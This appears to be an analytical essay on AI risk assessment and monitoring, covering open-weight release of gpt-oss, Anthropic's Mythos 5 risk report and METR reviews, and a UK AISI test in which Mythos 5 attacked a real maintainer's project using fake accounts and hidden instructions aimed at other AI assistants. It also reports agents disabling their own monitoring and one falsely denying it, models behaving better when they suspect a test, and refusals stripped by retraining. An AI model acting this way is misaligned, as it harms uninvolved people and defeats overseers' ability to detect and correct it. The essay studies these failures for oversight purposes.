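The claim of small added risk depended partly on timing. In SecureBio's tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, the strongest open model available to SecureBio at the time. While OpenAI was still testing, other developers released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss and so reduced the risk its release would add. OpenAI probably underestimated the two models' capabilities, because it did not retrain them for misuse.

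### The outside reviewers' comments

Three outside reviewers examined the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, 12 of them urgent. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. For example, it added a test with unpublished protocols and more training data on correcting protocols.

METR (2025) concluded that OpenAI had carried out five of METR's six urgent recommendations. The sixth, which OpenAI only partly addressed, was to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them. Part of the specification is therefore not public, and outsiders can read the published scores without knowing what score would have stopped the release.

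METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its statement before publication. METR's recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was wise, or what might happen if someone had more resources than the assumed attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result. An attacker could then start from the improved model without paying for the training.

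### Capabilities discovered after release

A capability test shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple. Many of the hacking failures came from poor time management, clumsy tool use and giving up too early, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. Better software around the same weights might correct some of these weaknesses, although none of the additional methods Wallace and colleagues tried improved scores by more than four percentage points.

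A mistake about capability costs more when the developer cannot respond to it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a developer has underestimated a model, and that misuse would then cost $10 million a month. If the developer hosts the model and needs three months to notice the problem and block the misuse, the expected loss is

0.01 × 3 × $10 million = $300,000

If the weights are public and the misuse continues for three years, the expected loss is

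0.01 × 36 × $10 million = $3.6 million

These figures are invented, but they show why the same test results might justify removing a monitor temporarily but not permanently. METR later found that the case for Anthropic's Claude models also rests on limited capability, but Anthropic can still change the monitoring around those models.

The harm from a mistake can also shrink over time, because attackers have less reason to use gpt-oss once stronger open models exist. But each stronger open model also makes it easier for the next developer to claim that its release adds little risk. If ten successive releases each improve the best open model's score by two points, every developer can call its own contribution small, even though the total is 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and recommend judging a model's absolute risk as well as its added risk.

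### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the dangerous knowledge. Developers can instead remove documents on a dangerous subject from the training data, so that an attacker has to teach the model the subject rather than just get it to answer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents such filtering as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Unlike refusals, filtering could support an inability argument.

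OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company filtered harmful material, especially on biosecurity, out of the training data and roughly halved the data it used from several biology collections. To measure the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. After they removed refusals from both models, the two did about equally well in biology. This is weak evidence about how well thorough filtering would work, because much of the biology data remained and the models may have differed in other ways.

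Even thorough filtering may not help if the model can look up the missing information. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in their biology version to removing refusals and using a web browser. They did not try further training on the documents that had been filtered out, so they could not say how much an attacker would gain by doing so.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. A developer can leave papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data and still have a useful general model, but hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skills. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes filtering as promising only for capabilities that depend on specialised knowledge, and says even that is an open research question.

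### The case for publishing weights

Publishing weights also has benefits that a monitored service can't fully match. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single 80 GB graphics processor, and the smaller one on a computer with 16 GB of memory, so a clinic could use either without sending patients' records to another company. OpenAI reports that the larger model nearly matched o3 on a test of realistic health conversations. It expects open models to be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost can be obstacles.

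Open weights also let outside researchers examine and change a model without its developer's permission. Thinking Machines Lab argues that without this access, the expertise needed to build and govern AI could become concentrated in a few companies. *Media Monitor* cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models.

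Monitoring sometimes also blocks the people it should protect. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used an open model during an attack after a commercial one refused to help. Under the removal rule from the discussion of Sizewell B, such refusals count as false alarms, and lost privacy and access count as further harms from the monitor.

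Even prominent critics accept much of this. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denies that Anthropic has ever advocated banning open models. The dispute is mainly about models for which the inability argument fails.

### Open-weight models in 2026

The reasoning behind gpt-oss remained influential when Thinking Machines Lab released its Inkling models in 2026. The lab also trained its models for worst-case misuse and concluded that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. Thinking Machines Lab does not consider the comparison with existing models sufficient, and it also examined whether Inkling would make harmful capabilities easier to use. For powerful models, it suggests widening access in stages, for example by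 starting with a monitored service, so that the developer can learn from real use before giving up its monitor.

In cybersecurity, the inability argument stopped working for the strongest open models within about a year. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish without human help, and gave access only to trusted defenders. In August the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that it has similar abilities. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but a US government centre that tests AI models also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable for an open model. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts,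 compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Stronger refusals would have made casual misuse harder, but the experiments on gpt-oss suggest that a capable attacker could have trained the model to stop refusing. The more basic problem was that the published weights contained the capability.

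So far there is little public evidence of serious harm. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who found no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but the weights had been public for little more than a month, and victims may not know which model an attacker used.

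There seems to be no clear public case of a developer withholding weights specifically because an inability argument had failed. Meta comes closest. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) announced an open model in October, but *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company kept its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. Safety may have played a part, but a company also has commercial reasons not to give away its best model.

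TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes a policy from December under which DeepSeek rates each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. When DeepSeek tests models intended for open release, it will leave out the safeguards of its online service. If a model matches the world's leading models in one of these areas, the company will not publish its weights without documented evidence that the model stays safely below certain "red lines".

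The policy lets DeepSeek release models that are weaker than the strongest open one without the additional risk analysis. After GLM-5.3, a model could fall into this group for cyberattacks and still build working attacks by itself. Whether DeepSeek would publish such a model depends on how strictly it applies its ordinary safety tests.

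## Claude Mythos 5 with and without safeguards

Unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, Anthropic has kept the model weights of Claude Mythos 5 private, so it can still change how it monitors the model, which came into use in June 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, explains why the company thinks the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, had tested the model in July with internet access and without its safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to the test.

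### Eight pathways to catastrophe

A model is misaligned if it pursues goals, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. Anthropic considers what a misaligned model could do with powerful tools and permissions inside an organisation, and names eight pathways to catastrophic harm:

1. The model quietly makes less than its full effort on safety research (sandbagging).
2. It deliberately undermines particular safety projects.
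3. It hides code that will help future misaligned models.
4. It poisons the training data of future models.
5. It copies its own weights to outside computers and runs there independently.
6. It keeps a hidden copy of itself running on Anthropic's systems.
7. It undermines research at other large AI developers.
8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

Anthropic used the same eight pathways in its previous report, in February. The list leaves out smaller harms, which ordinary monitors also exist to prevent. In July, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on a stranger's software project to finish an exercise, and such an attack does not fit neatly under any of the eight pathways. A low rating for catastrophic risk would therefore not be enough to justify removing a monitor that stops such attacks.

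### How the argument fits together

Anthropic divides the risk by type of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind people have already seen examples of. For unknown misalignment, the company considers only severe cases. Pervasive misalignment would affect the model's behaviour in many situations, while context-dependent misalignment would appear only in particular ones. For each type, the risk is the likelihood that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would do if nothing stopped it and by the likelihood that the safeguards fail.

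| Type of misalignment | Likelihood that it exists | Harm if nothing stops it | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm (Claim 4) | Included in the previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

Two further claims are that the eight pathways cover the important dangers (Claim 7) and that the risk from someone deliberately building a misaligned model is low (Claim 8). As of 15 July 2026, the case covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that is slightly more capable overall.

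Claim 3 rests mostly on static evidence. Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, its experiments in deliberately training models to misbehave, its knowledge of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment, which tests whether a model acts as intended. The experiments produced misbehaviour that was easy to notice, which suggests accidental misalignment of the same severity would also be noticeable. Anthropic became less confident in this inference after OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face.

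Claims 5 and 6 depend on monitoring. Anthropic runs automated reviews of its models' past activity, and it has barriers that can stop an action before it happens, including isolated test environments, reviews of code changes and classifiers that block some requests. It makes weaker claims about how well these measures work against pervasive misalignment than against the other two types.

The whole argument relies on the models' limited capability. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. This is an inability argument like OpenAI's for gpt-oss, but it concerns hiding misconduct rather than helping to build a weapon. Limited capability also supports Claim 4, since a model would have to get many steps right in succession to cause a catastrophe.

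### Monitoring as part of the static evidence

Much of this argument relies on the inference that covert misbehaviour is unlikely because we have seen none. That inference is valid only if someone was looking for covert misbehaviour and would probably have seen it if it had occurred.

Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has severe pervasive misalignment, and that its tests and monitors together would reveal such misalignment 90% of the time. If they reveal nothing, the chance falls to

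(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

If the tests and monitors would reveal it only half the time, the chance falls to 5.3%. With nobody looking, it stays at 10%.

Monitoring therefore enters the calculation twice. Suppose the safeguards would also fail to prevent harm from a misaligned model 30% of the time. The chance of unprevented harm is then about 1.1% × 0.3, or 0.33%. For a model that nobody had tested or monitored, it would be 10%, about 30 times as high. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic gives only verbal ratings, but any similar argument has the same structure.

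A developer who stops monitoring a model keeps the evidence already gathered about it, as long as neither the model nor its uses change. In the example, the risk at first rises only from 0.33% to 1.1%. The larger loss comes with the next model, because the developer would have much less evidence about it without having monitored the current one. Anthropic relies on such evidence under Claim 3, where one of its arguments is that earlier Claude models showed no severe pervasive misalignment and that it trained the new ones in similar ways.

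The same dependence appears in Anthropic's argument that it could stop most reversible harms. A misaligned model would probably make several attempts, some of them would take place where monitors operate, the monitors would recognise at least one, and the company would then act. Suppose 60% of attempts take place under a monitor that recognises half of what it sees. Each attempt then has a 30% chance of detection, and ten independent attempts have a chance of

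1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

of producing at least one alarm. But the attempts may not be independent. If there is a 20% chance that the monitor has a blind spot for this kind of action, the chance of an alarm can never exceed 80%, however many attempts the model makes. Repetition doesn't help much with irreversible harm either, and Anthropic argues separately about that. In a pilot report on earlier models, Anthropic (2025) had already written that its evidence offered less reassurance about harm from one-off actions than about harm that requires long, reliable and undetected work.

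### Gaps that nobody chose

Anthropic's disclosures show that monitoring can lapse without anyone deciding to remove it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, lists in its table of contents an instance in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. The absence of alarms from those agents is no evidence that they behaved well, and they had the kind of permissions that several of the eight pathways would require. A static argument that relies on monitoring needs a record of which agents the monitors covered.

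Another lapse lasted much longer. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and, as a result, changed its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. A simple assumption monitor could reveal such a gap within a day or so by regularly sending harmless test requests that the classifier should block and checking whether any get through.

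Searches of old records can also miss incidents. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for other cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, the organisation that had reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. They included a fourth incident, from January.

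The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is fairly strong evidence about what had already happened, but it came seven months after the first incident. The search also relied on a Claude model to recognise misconduct by other Claude models, which might share its blind spots.

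### METR's reviews

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capability was limited, rather than because of the company's safeguards or its alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as intended. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

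METR's doubts about the monitoring are a better reason to repair it than to remove it. If the monitoring is weak and the current models can't cause a catastrophe anyway, switching it off might add little risk of one. But the argument from limited capability stops holding as models improve, and Anthropic needs some way to notice when that happens. Anthropic itself lists the possibilities that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale and that its models might already have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

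Anthropic's risk ratings have risen, which supports this. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) summarises the company's view that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues used only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. For a review of Claude Opus 4.6 in March, METR (2026) had also used its own measurements of how long a software task the model could complete. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a wider pilot study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Its assessment period ended on 16 March, nearly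 three months before Mythos 5 came into use, which shows how quickly outside evidence about the leading models becomes dated.

For its own hacking incidents, Anthropic has agreed to let METR see a wide range of transcripts and question employees, who may share confidential information. This access should let METR check how the monitors performed instead of relying on Anthropic's description.

### The attack in UK AISI's test

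UK AISI tested the models on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. To measure the most each model could do, the institute switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. It also deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

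In the worst case, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, an attempt to reach a target by corrupting software the target might use. It submitted a malicious change to a public software project, created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it, and left hidden instructions meant to mislead other AI coding assistants. The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

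The institute discovered the problem on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. This detection did not depend on the model's account of its actions, which mattered because Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated "personas" within the exercise.

This description might have misled a monitor that relied on it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that the company's after-the-event monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in one of Anthropic's own incidents, because the model's mistaken reasoning made the conduct look justified.

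### Replaying the attack with more evidence

Järviniemi and colleagues at UK AISI wanted to know whether Mythos 5 attacked because it had honestly mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. If so, better information should have prevented the attack.

Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so the software around it periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change and removed wording that wrongly described people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the model was on the real internet. From each edited summary, they either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the maintainer. Another program simulated the results of the model's actions,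 so nothing reached the internet.

Once it had about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it continued the task instead, the clarifications made no difference. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack. It still attacked in three of 25 runs, which is alarming but a large improvement. This suggests that a direct prohibition influenced the model far more than facts that should have led it to the same conclusion. But developers can't rely on prohibitions alone, because someone has to foresee each action that needs one, and an instruction that fails in 12% of runs is much weaker than a gate that makes the action impossible.

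Five of the other six models in the main comparison also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions remained clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but was slight or absent for the others.

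This gap matters for static assurance because asking questions is an easy and common way to test a model. An evaluator who asked Mythos 5 about the attack would have received the right answer but learned little about what the model would do hours into a difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long tasks, but they lacked the training details needed to test this.

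The researchers also listed 15 invalid reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that would let them carry on. The most common, found in 90% of responses, was that the project contained an instruction file for Claude, but many human programmers use Claude and keep such a file. Another was that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise.

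UK AISI calls this motivated reasoning, and thinks it probably came from a drive to complete the task rather than a wish to do harm. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes Anthropic's own earlier incidents to the same fault, along with a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task and a failure of operational security. The explanation is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached their decisions.

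### Newer models and evaluation awareness

To measure how common such attacks are, the researchers wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a clearly stated target, and ran eight models on them with the cyber safeguards off. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. For the runs where a model did not go through with an attack, it also shows the main reason found in the model's written reasoning.

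| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
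| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code, but they mostly held back for different stated or apparent reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because of an obstacle, such as a check that blocks automated sign-ups, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. Its successors went ahead more often. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be wrong or out of scope, which is the kind of evidence a developer would need before relying on training alone.

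By the rule for failure-free trials, even 300 clean runs support only a rate below about 1%. These were three runs on each of 100 challenges, so they are less informative than runs on 300 different challenges would be. If a fleet of agents ran 100,000 similar tasks, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 1,000 attempted attacks.

Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was taking an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Both figures were much higher for the newer Claude models, which could make those models look safer than they are if they behave better when they suspect a test.

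Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never attacks in those, but attacks in 10% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests. Testers would observe attacks in 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of runs. If the model rarely mistook ordinary use for a test, it would attack in nearly 10% of similar tasks in ordinary use.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of testing explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the training, which seems right, since both changed together. Monitoring the models in ordinary use could help settle the question, because they would have less reason to suspect a test. Removing the monitor before the question is settled would eliminate one of the better ways to find out whether it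 is still needed.

A model may instead decide that its surroundings are fake. This can make it look more dangerous than it is, since an attack on a simulated person harms nobody. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning invented results, which was true. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it still attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. But Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that real people were simulated, and OpenAI has found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. At that rate, a million real tasks would include 7,600 such cases. UK AISI therefore recommends treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that its surroundings are fake.

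### What the test says about alignment training alone

The July test removed two layers of protection, the cyber safeguards and the barrier between the test network and the internet, and left alignment training to prevent harm. The training failed to do so, which shows that it was not sufficient by itself for that kind of task. One failure is enough to show this, but a single test without harm would not have shown that the training was sufficient.

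The test's failure rate of 21% (9 of 43 runs) can't be applied to ordinary use, because the tasks were difficult hacking challenges, in which a model is told to break into things and may run out of legitimate ways to do so. A request for help with a spreadsheet doesn't create that pressure. For similar challenges, though, the rate is high enough to justify keeping a monitor. If each bad run cost $10,000 and a monitor stopped half of them, it would save about $1,050 per run, and few monitors cost close to that much.

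It is also unclear how well the missing safeguards would have worked. UK AISI describes such classifiers as designed to block unsanctioned activity, and Anthropic has said that the safeguards on its released models would add a layer of protection that was absent in its own incidents. But nobody has published results for the same model attempting the same challenges with the safeguards on. Applying the removal rule requires both the rate of failures and the share of them that a monitor misses, and the July test measured only the first. Rerunning the 100 simulated challenges with the classifiers on would supply much of the missing data without putting anyone at risk.

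In the earlier *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed sabotage of research in four models. The July attack doesn't contradict this result, because Mythos 5 was a different model doing a different kind of work, but a developer who had treated the result as evidence of general good behaviour would have been mistaken. UK AISI considers such tests much harder than capability tests, because the tester has to find out what a model will do when it gets the chance, as well as what it can do. As with honesty, there is no formal specification of "stay within the task" that could replace sampling.

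In response, UK AISI has tightened the isolation of its test systems and added monitoring. It argues that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

### Agents that weaken their own monitoring

An AI agent with enough permissions can also remove a monitor itself. In October 2026 ABC News reported, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, that OpenAI had described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might merely have been too persistent with a task, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

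Whatever the cause, a monitor whose settings the agent can change is only as reliable as the agent. If there are no alarms, the agent may have behaved well or may have switched the alarm off. The false denial also shows why asking the agent is not an adequate check.

Static assurance could help here, because whether a program can write to a particular file or stop a particular process is a precise question about access, much like the properties that seL4's integrity proof covers. A developer could prove, or at least test thoroughly, that no agent can reach the monitor's settings or logs. Such a proof would make the monitor more trustworthy but would not be a reason to remove it.

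### What monitoring language models costs

The simplest drawback of a runtime monitor is the computing it uses. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic found that an early set of classifiers, which screened both requests and answers, added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later design that uses about one-fortieth of the computing of a classifier that reads each whole exchange. It runs a light check on all traffic and a heavier one only on suspicious cases. Anthropic's search of 481 million old transcripts also worked in stages, with the first pass leaving fewer than 2% for Claude to review. A monitor that adds about a quarter to the computing is an obvious candidate for removal, but the case for removing one that adds only one or two per cent has to rest on something else.

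Wrongful blocks have fallen too. The 2025 classifiers raised the share of ordinary traffic that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points, and the later design refused 0.05% of it. For a service with a million ordinary requests a day, the 2025 classifiers would add 3,800 refusals, while the later design would refuse 500. These refusals affect some users more than others. A classifier that detects hacking rarely blocks someone writing a wedding speech but may repeatedly block a security team, as Hugging Face discovered during the attack on its systems. Safeguards that block dangerous actions also prevent evaluators from seeing what the model would have attempted, which is why UK AISI switched the classifiers off.

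The loss of privacy from monitoring is harder to measure. Most monitors of language models have to read what people write, and searching for old incidents requires stored records. In 2025 OpenAI kept abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, according to its developer documentation, while Anthropic's privacy guidance allowed it to keep conversations flagged by its classifiers for up to two years. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and under a 30-day limit the transcripts would have been deleted by March. Those transcripts came from the company's own tests, so keeping them exposed no customers. Applying the same search to customers' conversations would mean storing medical questions, business plans and other material that thieves or courts might later obtain.

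A developer can reduce this loss of privacy by limiting what the monitor reads. An agent's actions, such as the accounts it creates and the files it sends, usually reveal less about a customer than the whole conversation, and they are harder to explain away. UK AISI's security team, for example, needed only to notice that data was leaving the network.
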